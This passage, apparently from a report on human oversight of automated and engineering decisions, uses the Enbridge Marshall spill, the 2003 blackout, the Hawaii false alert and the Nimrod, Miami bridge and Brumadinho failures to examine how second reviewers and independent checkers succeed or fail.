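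The most explicit advice on second reviewers comes from outside infrastructure. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. The checklist includes a "4 eyes principle", under which more than one person independently oversees decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals' rights, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment, not as a test of legal compliance. It also warns that oversight cannot solve every problem and that institutions should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

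Much of the checklist would suit the grid company's engineer. Reviewers should have a limit on their workload and no other task while they review, and the institution should record how often they disagree with the system. It should also introduce simulated anomalies to keep them alert, like the planted faults in the experiments on feedback. The checklist doesn't require the second person to have separate evidence, so the grid company would have to add that requirement itself.

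The EDPS also recommends a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between reviewers, with senior managers involved where necessary. Few of the other rules cover such disagreements. If the engineer refuses the Wednesday outage and the operator insists, the engineer's veto is only advice if a manager can overrule him. The company could allow this for urgent work, but the manager should then have to read the 400 MW entry in the log and record her own reasons for going ahead.

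## Layered review in control rooms

In 2010 the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge already had a safeguard that most of these laws leave out. Operators who suspected a gap in the oil in a pipeline and could not close it within 10 minutes had to stop the pumps and shut the valves. The line could restart only after field staff had checked for a leak and found none, and a supervisor had given permission. A restart therefore needed a second approval and evidence from outside the control room. On the morning of 26 July 2010, control room staff got the approval but skipped the field check.

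Enbridge's Line 6B ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. Its controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, restarted the line twice and did not learn of the rupture for 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) estimates that the two restarts pumped out 683,436 of the 843,444 gallons of oil released. Reviewing the alarms could not have prevented the rupture, but refusing to restart the line would have prevented 81 per cent of the spill.

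### What the leak alarm measured

Enbridge's leak-detection program, the Material Balance System, calculated how much oil should be flowing through each section of pipe, compared this with the flow meter readings, and raised an alarm if the difference was too large. A 5-minute alarm indicated the largest leaks, and 20-minute and 2-hour alarms indicated smaller ones. An analyst in the control room then interpreted the alarm for the operator.

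The most common innocent explanation was column separation. If the pressure in a pipe falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, usually at a high point. The program's calculations assumed a pipe full of liquid, so a gap made them unreliable. The remedy is to raise the pressure, often by pumping in more oil.

A rupture also drains the pipe and leaves a gap, so the analysts could be right that the column had separated but wrong about why. They distrusted the leak detector because of a condition that a leak would produce.

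Other evidence could have distinguished the two explanations. The land around Marshall is nearly flat, rising at most 100 feet before the next pumping station, so column separation was unlikely there. Pumping should also have closed an ordinary gap and raised the pressure.

### Seventeen hours

The pipe broke while the operator was shutting it down for a planned 10-hour stop. Several pressure alarms appeared within seconds, and a 5-minute leak alarm followed. Enbridge's procedures listed a sudden pressure drop, the automatic shutdown of a pumping station and a leak alarm as signs of a leak, and required an emergency call to field staff if three such signs appeared. But pressure also changes during a normal shutdown. The analyst on duty blamed column separation, and the leak alarm soon cleared because the oil had stopped flowing. The cleared alarm reassured the staff, although the pressure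 at Marshall stayed at zero.

The night shift took over at about eight o'clock. The new operator and one of the two new shift leads later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the leak alarm to them. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information at a shift change but did not require them to write it down.

At 4:04 a.m. the night operator started the pumps, and eight minutes later he got another 5-minute alarm. A second analyst also diagnosed column separation. He then noticed that the program had the wrong settings for a pumping station that was closed for inspection, which gave him one more reason to distrust the alarms. After 10 minutes there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall, but a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping.

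Another operator suggested a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a line known to have a gap. Staff were supposed to calculate that time before starting, but a shift lead worked it out while the pumps were running and estimated 20 minutes. At about five o'clock, the operator running the line reported that the time was up. He was pumping 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia, Ontario, had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. If he had pumped at that rate for the full hour, 82 per cent of the oil was missing. An Enbridge procedure treated a difference of more than 10 per cent as a confirmed leak. The shift lead had him stop the line, but nobody declared a leak.

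The operator had already told a colleague at Sarnia that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two."

At 6:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, with the analyst on the line. The supervisor saw two possibilities, a leak or column separation. The analyst said the alarm was false because the program was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor told them to try the restart again. The Sarnia operator later said he had warned the analyst and both shift leads of a possible leak, and that the analyst had dismissed his concerns. The second restart lasted about half an hour and failed in the same way.

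The day shift came closer to finding the rupture. Its operator looked back through the recorded pressures, found the sudden drop from the evening before and told one of the two shift leads. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought it unnecessary because nobody had phoned to report a smell, and he did not object to starting the line a third time. At 11:17 a gas company employee phoned to report oil in a creek. The control room closed the valves on either side of the rupture within about a minute.

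| Reviewer | Separate information | View | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night operator | Pressures and pumping rate | Suspected a leak but continued | Could stop the line on his own authority |
| Night analyst | The leak-detection program's displays | Column separation | No formal command over the line |
| Night shift leads | An estimate of how much oil had drained away | Column separation | Could order a stop and ask for permission to restart |
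| On-call supervisor | Only what the others reported by phone | Try again | Could refuse a restart |
| Sarnia terminal operator | Deliveries at his end of the line | Suspected a leak | No part in the approval |
| Regional manager | None from the site | Not convinced of a leak | Could have sent someone to look |

### How they came to share one explanation

In 2010 analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. Almost all of the alarms could be correctly dismissed. Column separation was a familiar diagnosis, and the night analyst estimated that it caused three in five of the calls.

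But those figures covered all of Enbridge's pipelines. On Line 6B, the control room had attributed only three alarms to column separation in the year before the rupture, and none of those separations were near Marshall. Staff could have seen from the alarm history that an alarm there was unusual, but they did not check the history before accepting the diagnosis.

The two analysts reached the same conclusion about 10 hours apart. One had no previous experience of running pipelines and the other had been an operator for 20 years, but their agreement added little independent confirmation because they used the same program and the same rule for discounting it. The supervisor's agreement added even less, because his only information came from the people asking for permission.

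Nobody was clearly responsible for deciding whether there was a leak. The analysts were instructed to report that the program was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator, but the control room's procedures led operators to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false". The operator took "false" to mean that there was no leak, while the analyst later told investigators that it was the operator's job to judge that from the pressures. Under the alarm procedure, a "false" verdict from the analyst also allowed the line to restart without a supervisor's approval.

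The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, although he had no authority over the line. It compared this with a 1990 accident in Detroit, in which a captain who had just returned from a long absence let his first officer navigate on the ground in poor visibility. The first officer led them onto an active runway, where another aircraft hit theirs. Airlines have to train their crews to work as teams, but Enbridge trained its operators individually.

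The staff spent hours on the problem, so this was not ordinary social loafing. They mostly tried to explain how column separation could be so severe. They considered the closed pumping station, oil draining into low ground and an open valve at a terminal. Each could explain some missing oil, but considering them did not test whether the pipe was intact.

The lack of phone calls seemed to support them, but residents of Marshall had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched with a gas detector that was unlikely to register crude oil except at very close range, and the dispatchers never contacted Enbridge. People noticed the rupture, as the regional manager had expected, but he had wrongly assumed that he would hear about it.

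The zero pressure and the missing oil were strong evidence of a leak even at the time, and three operators had voiced doubts before anyone outside called. The warning signs were still less clear at four in the morning than they were to investigators who knew the outcome. The control room needed someone with the power to refuse a restart until a person near Marshall had checked the line.

### An earlier review that removed the right answer

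Enbridge had also missed a chance to find the crack five years earlier. In 2005 a contractor, PII, sent an inspection tool through Line 6B and found six defects in the section that later ruptured. A junior analyst classified them as crack fields, which are clusters of small cracks, but a supervisor changed the classification to "crack-like", meaning single cracks.

The second reviewer's change to the junior analyst's classification mattered because Enbridge dug up any crack field whose longest crack exceeded 2.5 inches. After the accident, PII re-examined the data and decided that the junior analyst had been right and the reviewer wrong. The longest crack in the defect that failed measured 3.5 inches, so Enbridge would probably have excavated it under the original classification. If Enbridge had received both classifications, the disagreement would have been a reason to dig.

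Enbridge then made an error much like using the stale limit in the line-outage example. To calculate how much pressure the cracked pipe could withstand, it used a wall thickness of 0.285 inches from the crack inspection. The pipe's nominal thickness was 0.25 inches, and an inspection in 2004 had measured the wall locally, but the crack team did not compare the figures. The thicker value raised the calculated pressure rating by 14 per cent. The NTSB repeated the calculation and found that using the nominal thickness would have put the defect on the excavation list.

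### What Enbridge changed

Enbridge adopted the 10-minute rule after a 1991 accident in which its Edmonton staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments for alarms on another line, and pumped oil into a rupture in Minnesota for more than an hour. By 2010 staff had become used to exceeding the limit. Most of the alarms had turned out to be harmless, so each violation seemed to confirm that the rule was too strict.

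After the Marshall rupture, Enbridge banned staff from overriding approved procedures and introduced written handovers between shifts. It added technical specialists to the control room, installed more flow meters on Line 6B, and gave on-call managers a list of questions to ask before approving anything. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2016), a settlement between Enbridge and the US government, records that a new department has staff on every shift to help analyse leak alarms.

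The list of questions may be the most useful of these changes for a second signer. A supervisor who has to ask who has looked at the pipe will notice if nobody has. Enbridge's instruction that analysts report only whether an alarm was valid is more doubtful. It stops them from proposing a restart, but a one-word answer hides the assumption behind it. In 2010 the most accurate answer would have been that analysts could not tell from the program whether the alarm was valid.

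Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board (2013), inspected Enbridge's Edmonton control room three years after the rupture, found outstanding issues and ordered the company to address them.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

At Marshall, several reviewers shared the same mistaken explanation. In the North American blackout of 2003, two separate layers of review stopped working on the same afternoon. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

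The first layer was the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its alarm program stalled at about 2:14 p.m., and a backup server failed soon after taking over. For more than an hour, the operators did not realise that they had no alarms. Meanwhile, overloaded or sagging lines in the Cleveland area began to touch trees and disconnect. A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and thought nothing was wrong.

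The second layer was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the reliability coordinator that monitored the grids of many utilities. Its main tool was a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from thousands of meter readings, some of them missing or slightly wrong.

A state estimator looks for the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings and also obey the laws of electricity. In the usual method, it minimises the sum of the squared differences between readings and calculated values, giving more weight to the more accurate meters:

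total mismatch = Σ (reading − calculated value)² / (typical meter error)²

In the line-outage example, the two identical lines left in service must carry equal flows. Their meters might read 238 and 246 MW, while a third meter measures a total of 480 MW. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is about 241 MW per line. Each reading is then within 6 MW of its calculated value, so the operator can trust the estimate.

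Now suppose that the model wrongly shows the third line in service. The meters read 240, 240 and 0 MW, for a total of 480 MW. Three identical lines in service would share the flow equally, so the program's best estimate is 160 MW each. That is 80 MW too low for two of the lines and 160 MW too high for the third. The large mismatch shows that something in the model is wrong, but an engineer still has to find out what.

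MISO had a similar problem shortly after noon, when its estimator's model still showed a disconnected line in Indiana as in service. To find the problem, an analyst stopped the program from running automatically every five minutes. The analyst solved it by about one o'clock but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. Colleagues noticed at about 2:40, but by then the model was missing the status of another line, and the program again failed to reach a solution. It returned to full automatic operation at 4:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade across the region.

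Without a working estimator, MISO could not run its contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line in turn. So it could not warn FirstEnergy in time that losing one more line would overload others. FirstEnergy could have relieved its lines by cutting off some customers, and MISO could have told it to. The investigators' simulations suggested that disconnecting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4 per cent of what the blackout later cut off, would have been enough.

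The two layers had different owners, used different software and failed for unrelated reasons. Their failures overlapped largely because each lasted so long. Suppose two safeguards each fail independently once in a 30-day month. If someone restores each in 5 minutes, each is out of service 0.012 per cent of the time. If it takes four hours, each is out 0.56 per cent of the time, 48 times as much. The chance that both are out at a given moment is the chance that one is out multiplied by the chance that the other is, so it becomes 48 × 48, or about 2,300, times as high.

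A company can therefore gain more from noticing quickly that a checker has stopped than from adding a third checker. A simple method is to send a test alarm every few minutes and alert the operator if the alarm does not arrive. In the line-outage example, the control room should refuse to open the line if the checking program has not recently completed a run, instead of treating the absence of an objection as approval.

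The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) named inadequate diagnostic support from the reliability coordinator as one of four groups of causes. The others were poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition and inadequate tree trimming. According to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), the task force called for mandatory reliability standards, better operator training and funding that would make reliability bodies independent of the companies they oversee. Legislators made the standards mandatory in 2005. Independent funding makes it easier for a reliability body to criticise a utility, but it would not have restarted MISO's state estimator.

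### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent phones and broadcasters across the state a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. He confirmed the alert at a software prompt, and nobody else had to approve it.

Next TV's *FCC* reported that the officer said he had mistaken the drill for a real attack, but that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was not sure whether to believe him. If he was telling the truth, the confirmation prompt could not have helped, because he meant to send the alert. A colleague might have stopped him, since others in the room had understood that it was a drill. Hawaii's investigation also blamed poor software design and insufficient management controls, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

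The agency afterwards required two people to send an alert or a test, but a second signature does not speed up the withdrawal of a false alert. Much of the harm came from the slow correction, for which the agency had no plan. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself.

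### Reviews that stopped something

After the Marshall rupture, a second approval worked as intended. The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, ordered Enbridge not to reopen Line 6B without its permission. Enbridge submitted a restart plan on 9 August 2010, and PHMSA rejected it the next day because it did not show that the rest of the line was safe. The regulator demanded at least four excavations and a high-pressure water test. It then set further conditions on repairs, and on 22 September it approved a revised plan to reopen the line in stages at reduced pressure.

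PHMSA used its power of refusal to get new evidence instead of another opinion. It is hard to say whether the agency caught a dangerous mistake, because the section with the original rupture passed the pressure test and nobody knows what would have happened under the first plan. Refusing a plan often prevents the events that would have shown whether the refusal was necessary.

The benefit of a second check is easier to see when the danger is visible. In February 2023 an air traffic controller in Austin, Texas, cleared a cargo plane to land and an airliner to take off on the same runway in thick fog. The cargo crew saw the airliner ahead and climbed away, passing within about 200 feet of it. The pilots could correct the controller because they had a view from the cockpit that he lacked. Federal investigators examined the case because the aircraft came so close. If the crew had questioned the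 clearance two minutes earlier, the incident might have been only a brief radio exchange.

Most catches are like that earlier exchange. When a reliability coordinator tells a local operator to postpone an outage, the instruction may correct an error or respond to a change in the weather, and it may be impossible to tell which from the log. When a Category 3 checker finds a mistake in a bridge design, the designer corrects the drawing and the bridge stands. The designer has a reason to keep the mistake private, and the checker has little reason to publish it.

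Confidential reporting schemes recover some of these cases. CROSS collects reports on structural safety and publishes them without names, and NASA runs a similar scheme for aviation. The reports are a good source of examples, including mistakes that someone found before they caused harm. But because people choose what to report, a rise in reports could mean more errors, better checking or a successful publicity campaign. NASA therefore warns against using its reports to estimate how common a problem is.

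### Why accident reports cannot give a success rate

Suppose two grid companies each face 100 faulty recommendations a year, and one in five of those that get past the second signer causes an accident. At one company the second signer catches 90, so 10 get through and cause two accidents. At the other the second signer catches 45, so 55 get through and cause 11.

All 13 accident reports will describe a second signer who failed. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that second signatures never work, even though one of the signers stops nine faults in ten. The companies have different numbers of accidents, but we can't judge the signers by those numbers unless we know how many faults each signer faced. A collection of success stories has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the faults the signers missed.

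Accident reports are still the best evidence of how layers of review fail. They can show that a supervisor had no independent information, or that an analyst had switched off a program and forgotten to turn it back on. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen this way. Measuring how common such failures are, and how often the same arrangement works, requires records of routine operations.

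Leak alarms are a promising source of such records, because a large leak eventually becomes visible whatever the reviewers decided. A company could log each verdict before anyone knows the outcome, then compare it with what happened. The 2016 settlement also requires regular reporting, and Enbridge (2018) attached a report on its leak alarms to its compliance report for the second half of 2017.

Even with complete records, answering the question would take a long time, because ruptures are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that reviewers miss fewer than one leak in ten, a company would have to see them recognise 29 real leaks in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulated leaks. In 2010 Enbridge's operators practised on simulated leaks, but the simulators had no Material Balance System alarms. The operators learned to recognise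 a leak from the pressures alone, and never practised responding to an analyst who told them an alarm was false.

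## When outside checkers approved what later failed

An aircraft, a footbridge and a mining dam failed between 2006 and 2019 after outside firms had approved them or the safety work behind them. Inquiries have examined in detail what the second signers did and what happened to them afterwards, so these cases are useful here even though none of the approvals concerned an automated decision.

### Nimrod XV230

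On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The design flaws behind the fire were introduced between 1969 and 1989. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had a good opportunity to find them between 2001 and 2005, when it had a safety case drawn up for the fleet. A safety case sets out what could go wrong with a system and the argument, with evidence, that the risks are under control.

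BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the MOD's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a former government research organisation, was the independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave later led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

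BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately withheld the number of hazards that remained. The project team signed off the work and later rated the fire risk from the duct as tolerable.

QinetiQ could have found the gaps just by reading BAE Systems' reports, but it signed off the work without reading any of them. It also sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and never clarified its own role. The project team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ's signature therefore gave the MOD the impression that the work had been checked, though neither QinetiQ nor the project team had defined what the check involved.

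QinetiQ's customer was the MOD, not BAE Systems, so BAE was not paying the checker of its own safety case. But the MOD's project team needed the safety case finished. QinetiQ was also becoming a commercial company. The government decided in early 2002 to sell a minority stake to a strategic partner, according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). *The Privatization of Qinetiq*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, asks whether such a company can give independent advice when it often belongs to a consortium bidding for work.

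Haddon-Cave mainly criticised QinetiQ for being "lax and compliant". Internal barriers between its advisers and its sales staff would not have made anyone read the reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. A refusal by QinetiQ alone might not have, because the project team might have closed the open hazards as carelessly as it rated the duct.

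The review criticised ten people: two at QinetiQ, three at BAE Systems, three in the project team and two in senior defence posts. The criticism was serious and public, but it was not a court judgment. QinetiQ appointed a former High Court judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to examine its advisory work, and GovCon Wire (2010) reports that the company then created the post of Group Safety Director on his recommendation. The defence secretary apologised to Parliament, as The Independent reported. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority.

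He also recommended bringing safety cases back in-house, which fits his criticism that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". An independent authority can question an organisation's reasoning only if someone in the organisation has done the reasoning and can explain it.

### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018 an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below, killing a bridge worker and five people in vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, which had miscalculated both the load on one joint and the load it could carry. The joint connected two truss members to the deck. A second firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design and missed the errors, and the NTSB named this inadequate review as a contributing cause.

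The university hired a contractor, the contractor hired FIGG as designer, and FIGG hired Louis Berger as checker, according to a presentation by NSPE, a society of professional engineers. FIGG thus chose its own checker, paid it and negotiated what it would check.

According to the NTSB's full accident report, Louis Berger first proposed $110,000 for ten weeks' work, and the two firms settled on $61,000 and seven weeks. The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the agreed budget and time did not allow for it. He built his own computer model of the finished bridge but did not model the stages of construction. The bridge fell during one of those stages, five days after the contractor moved the main span into place.

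Louis Berger had some technical independence because it did more than check FIGG's arithmetic, but that did not help with a joint it did not analyse. Florida's rules required a comprehensive verification of the design, and the two firms had agreed on less. The reviewer could have refused to certify the plans, or at least noted on the certificate that he had not checked the joints.

Global Construction Review reports that Louis Berger also lacked the state transport department's qualification for independent peer reviews. Equipment World's *NTSB* says the National Transportation Safety Board criticized the state, the university, the contractor and the inspection firm for failures of oversight, including not closing the road.

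Large cracks had appeared near the joint three weeks before the collapse. FIGG's lead engineer did not recognise what they meant or get an independent review of his plan to deal with them. The bridge fell while workers were tightening steel rods in the cracked member as part of that plan. Even a perfect review of the original design would not have covered this plan.

Victims and their families sued FIGG, Louis Berger and other companies, and later settled. In 2020 the Federal Highway Administration suspended FIGG from federally funded work and proposed a ten-year ban. The NTSB recommended that Florida require peer reviewers to verify the forces at every joint, which would stop a designer and a reviewer from agreeing to skip that check.

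### The Brumadinho dam

A mining waste dam owned by the company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, on 25 January 2019. The collapse killed 272 people, a count that includes two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable.

This declaration was close to a true second signature. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) reports that a dam's owner must submit one to the national mining agency twice a year and stop operations if it doesn't. A refusal would have had immediate consequences for Vale, which was paying for the assessment.

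Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, the strength that holds the dam in place divided by the forces that could move it. In theory the dam fails when the factor drops below 1, and engineers require a margin above that because they can't measure the strength exactly. TÜV SÜD's review of June 2018 gave a factor of 1.09 for a sudden loss of strength in the waste, whereas specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The dispute is largely about whether TÜV SÜD could properly declare the dam stable with such a small margin.

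In 2022 Brazil's comptroller general fined Vale, the client, about 86 million reais after finding that it had obstructed the mining agency's oversight, in part by submitting a positive declaration that should have been negative. Vale disputed this.

The accusations against TÜV SÜD remain unproven. State prosecutors say its Brazilian office knew of the risks and still issued a false report. According to Último Segundo, the prosecutors rely on internal emails from May 2018, which they say show that staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. They also say other certifiers had already pointed out risks. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that claimants in a civil case cite messages from the same month in which employees worried about losing contracts with Vale if TÜV SÜD refused to certify some of Vale's structures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's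 *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports a further accusation, that staff found the dam fell short of the required safety factor and switched to a faulty method of calculation.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In a statement quoted in Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), it says that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, that the dam was stable at the time, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. The German parent company adds that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the declarations without its involvement. It also argues that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse. The claimants reply that refusing to certify the dam would have led to evacuations, warnings and limits on operations. A court could accept both arguments, because the certification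 could have contributed to the deaths without causing the collapse.

Neither the main civil case nor the criminal case had produced a verdict by early December 2026:

- **Civil case in Munich.** Relatives and survivors, 1,456 in all, and two municipalities are seeking more than €600 million. The case began in 2019, and the court is applying Brazilian law. It began hearing TÜV SÜD engineers on 2 December 2026 and will probably not rule before 2027.
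- **Criminal case in Brazil.** Prosecutors charged two companies and 16 people in February 2020, but a dispute over which court should hear the case lasted until December 2022, according to ECCHR (2026), a legal campaign group. Hearings began in February 2026 with 17 defendants, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026) reports, and the schedule runs to May 2027.
- **Criminal investigation in Munich.** In May 2026 prosecutors said they expected to finish by the end of the year or early in 2027.

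A court has already barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports of this kind in Brazil. Vale had agreed by 2021 to pay about €6 billion in damages, according to Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*.

### Does liability improve checking?

| | Nimrod | Florida bridge | Brumadinho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the check | Advice on the safety case, never clearly defined | The finished bridge, without the joints or the construction stages | The stability of the dam |
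| Evidence the checker used | None of BAE Systems' reports | The plans and its own model | Its own analysis of the dam, which prosecutors say showed the danger |
| Who paid | The MOD, which needed the safety case | The designer | The dam's owner |
| Power to refuse | Could withhold its sign-off | Could withhold its certificate | Could withhold a declaration without which operations had to stop |
| Consequences for the checker | Public criticism, an internal inquiry and a new safety post | Named as a contributor; civil settlements | A ban on new reports in Brazil; civil and criminal cases without a verdict |
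| Consequences for the first decision-maker | Public criticism of BAE Systems and MOD staff; reform of the MOD's safety system | Suspension from federally funded work; civil settlements | About €6 billion in agreed damages; criminal case without a verdict |

All three firms could have refused approval, so the lack of a formal veto doesn't explain what went wrong. The threat of damages or prosecution might give a checker a stronger reason to refuse, but it might also lead the checker to promise less.

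The two prices for the Florida review illustrate both effects. Suppose the extra $49,000 pays for an analysis of the joints, 1 design in 100 has a serious fault there, and the analysis raises the chance of finding it from 50 to 90 per cent. In 1,000 reviews, 10 designs have the fault and the analysis finds 4 more of them, at a cost of $49 million, or $12.25 million for each additional fault found. A firm that considered only its own costs would do the work if it expected to pay more than $12.25 million for each fault it missed. If only half of the missed faults led to a payment, the average payment would have to exceed $24.5 million.

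But the firm can instead exclude the joints from the contract. If courts uphold the exclusion, the firm saves the $49,000 and owes nothing when a joint fails. Its client also saves money and still gets a certificate. Higher damages then make the exclusion more attractive. They improve the check only if someone other than the two firms sets its minimum scope, or if the checker remains liable to the public for what it agreed to leave out.

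Only the Florida case clearly involved a narrow contract, and the record suggests it was narrow because the designer wanted a lower price, not because Louis Berger feared a lawsuit. QinetiQ's role was so vague that it could sign without knowing what it was supposed to have checked. The three cases are therefore consistent with both effects of liability but don't establish either. Accident reports also leave out the checkers whose care prevented a failure.

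Brumadinho illustrates a different problem: a certifier that refuses to sign will almost certainly lose the client immediately, while liability for signing is remote. If a certifier would lose $2 million in future profit by refusing and believes the dam has a 2 per cent chance of failing, it has a financial reason to refuse only if it expects a failure to cost it more than $100 million. Nearly eight years of litigation without a verdict weaken the threat of liability further, because the people who sign may have retired or changed employer before anyone has to pay.

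The owner may also bear all the liability. A lawyer for TÜV SÜD told the Munich court in 2021 that "it is the operator of the dam who is responsible for its stability". The argument has some merit, because Vale built up the waste and ran the site, and it should not be able to shift the blame onto its certifier. But Vale needed the declaration to keep operating, so the firm that signed it should have to explain its own decision.

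Courts treated the operator and the certifier differently after another Brazilian dam, at Mariana, collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people. In September 2026 an appeal court convicted the operator, Samarco, and three of its managers, according to Radio Temblor's *Brasil. Condena penal sin precedentes en el caso de Mariana*. The court upheld the acquittals of VogBR, the consultancy that had certified the dam, and of Samarco's owners, Vale and BHP. Both sides can still appeal. A certifier might reasonably conclude from this judgment that the operator bears most of the criminal risk.

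### Checkers whom the client does not choose

A client who chooses the checker can also replace one who refuses. Suppose each certifier has a 10 per cent chance of approving a particular unsafe dam, independently of the others. An owner who can ask five in turn and use the first approval has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting one. Extra checkers reduce missed faults when all of them must approve, but increase them when the client needs only one approval and can keep asking. If prosecutors are right that earlier certifiers had warned about the Brumadinho dam, the mining agency needed to see those warnings alongside the favourable declaration.

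The best evidence for taking the choice of checker away from the client comes from pollution audits. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories reduced their pollution.

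The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors and how much from the repeat measurements. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a dam. But the experiment tested the financial incentive directly, which three accident investigations can't do.

For infrastructure, a regulator could assign a qualified firm, set the minimum scope and pay the firm from a levy on owners. In some German states, the building authority already commissions the checking engineer. If a regulator had fixed the fee and scope, the designer of the Florida bridge could not have negotiated a review that left out the joints. A certifier in Brazil would not have had to worry about its next contract with Vale, as long as it did not also sell Vale other services.

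This arrangement has drawbacks besides the fee. The authority needs engineers who can judge which firms are competent, and Florida's transport department did not stop an unqualified firm from reviewing the bridge. An assigned firm may know the site less well than one that has worked there for years. In a specialised field, most qualified firms may already work for the owners, so excluding them could leave too few. RUSI raised a similar concern about QinetiQ, that the MOD might have to rely on consultants "at vast expense" if the company proved not to be independent.

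The body that appoints the checker must also have no stake in the approval. The MOD did not write the Nimrod reports, but its project team wanted the safety case completed. A government that owns a power company and appoints the firm that checks it would have the same conflict of interest.

A regulator could address parts of the problem more cheaply by letting owners choose their checker but requiring them to report every refusal to sign and explain every replacement of a checker. It could also ban contracts that exclude the most critical parts from the check, and require each certificate to list the documents the signer read and anything the signer did not check. QinetiQ would then have had to leave the list of documents blank or lie, and Louis Berger would have had to write that it had not analysed the joints.

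## Which decisions leave time for a second signature

A second person can approve a decision only if there is time. The firms that approved the Florida bridge and the Brumadinho dam had weeks or months to refuse, but a protective relay, the device that disconnects a transmission line after a short circuit, must act within a few hundredths of a second. When there is time, whether the approval is worth the delay depends largely on how easily someone could undo the result.

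### From milliseconds to weeks

The times below are orders of magnitude and vary between networks.

| Decision | Time available | Can someone undo it? | What a second person can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relay disconnects a faulty line | Milliseconds | Usually, but customers may already have lost power | The relay's settings |
| Software tells power plants how much to generate | Minutes | The next instructions can correct it, unless a line has tripped in the meantime | The program, its data sources and its limits |
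| A control room takes a line out for planned work | Hours or days | Easily until the crew starts work, then perhaps only after several hours | Each request |
| A company changes software, a line limit or a model | Days or weeks | By restoring the old version, but the damage may have spread | Each change |

A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a light, so no one can approve what a relay does before it acts. Dispatch is less clear-cut, because the grid operators in Texas and California recalculate it about every five minutes. That gives someone time to glance at each result, but not to recheck the instructions for hundreds of power plants.

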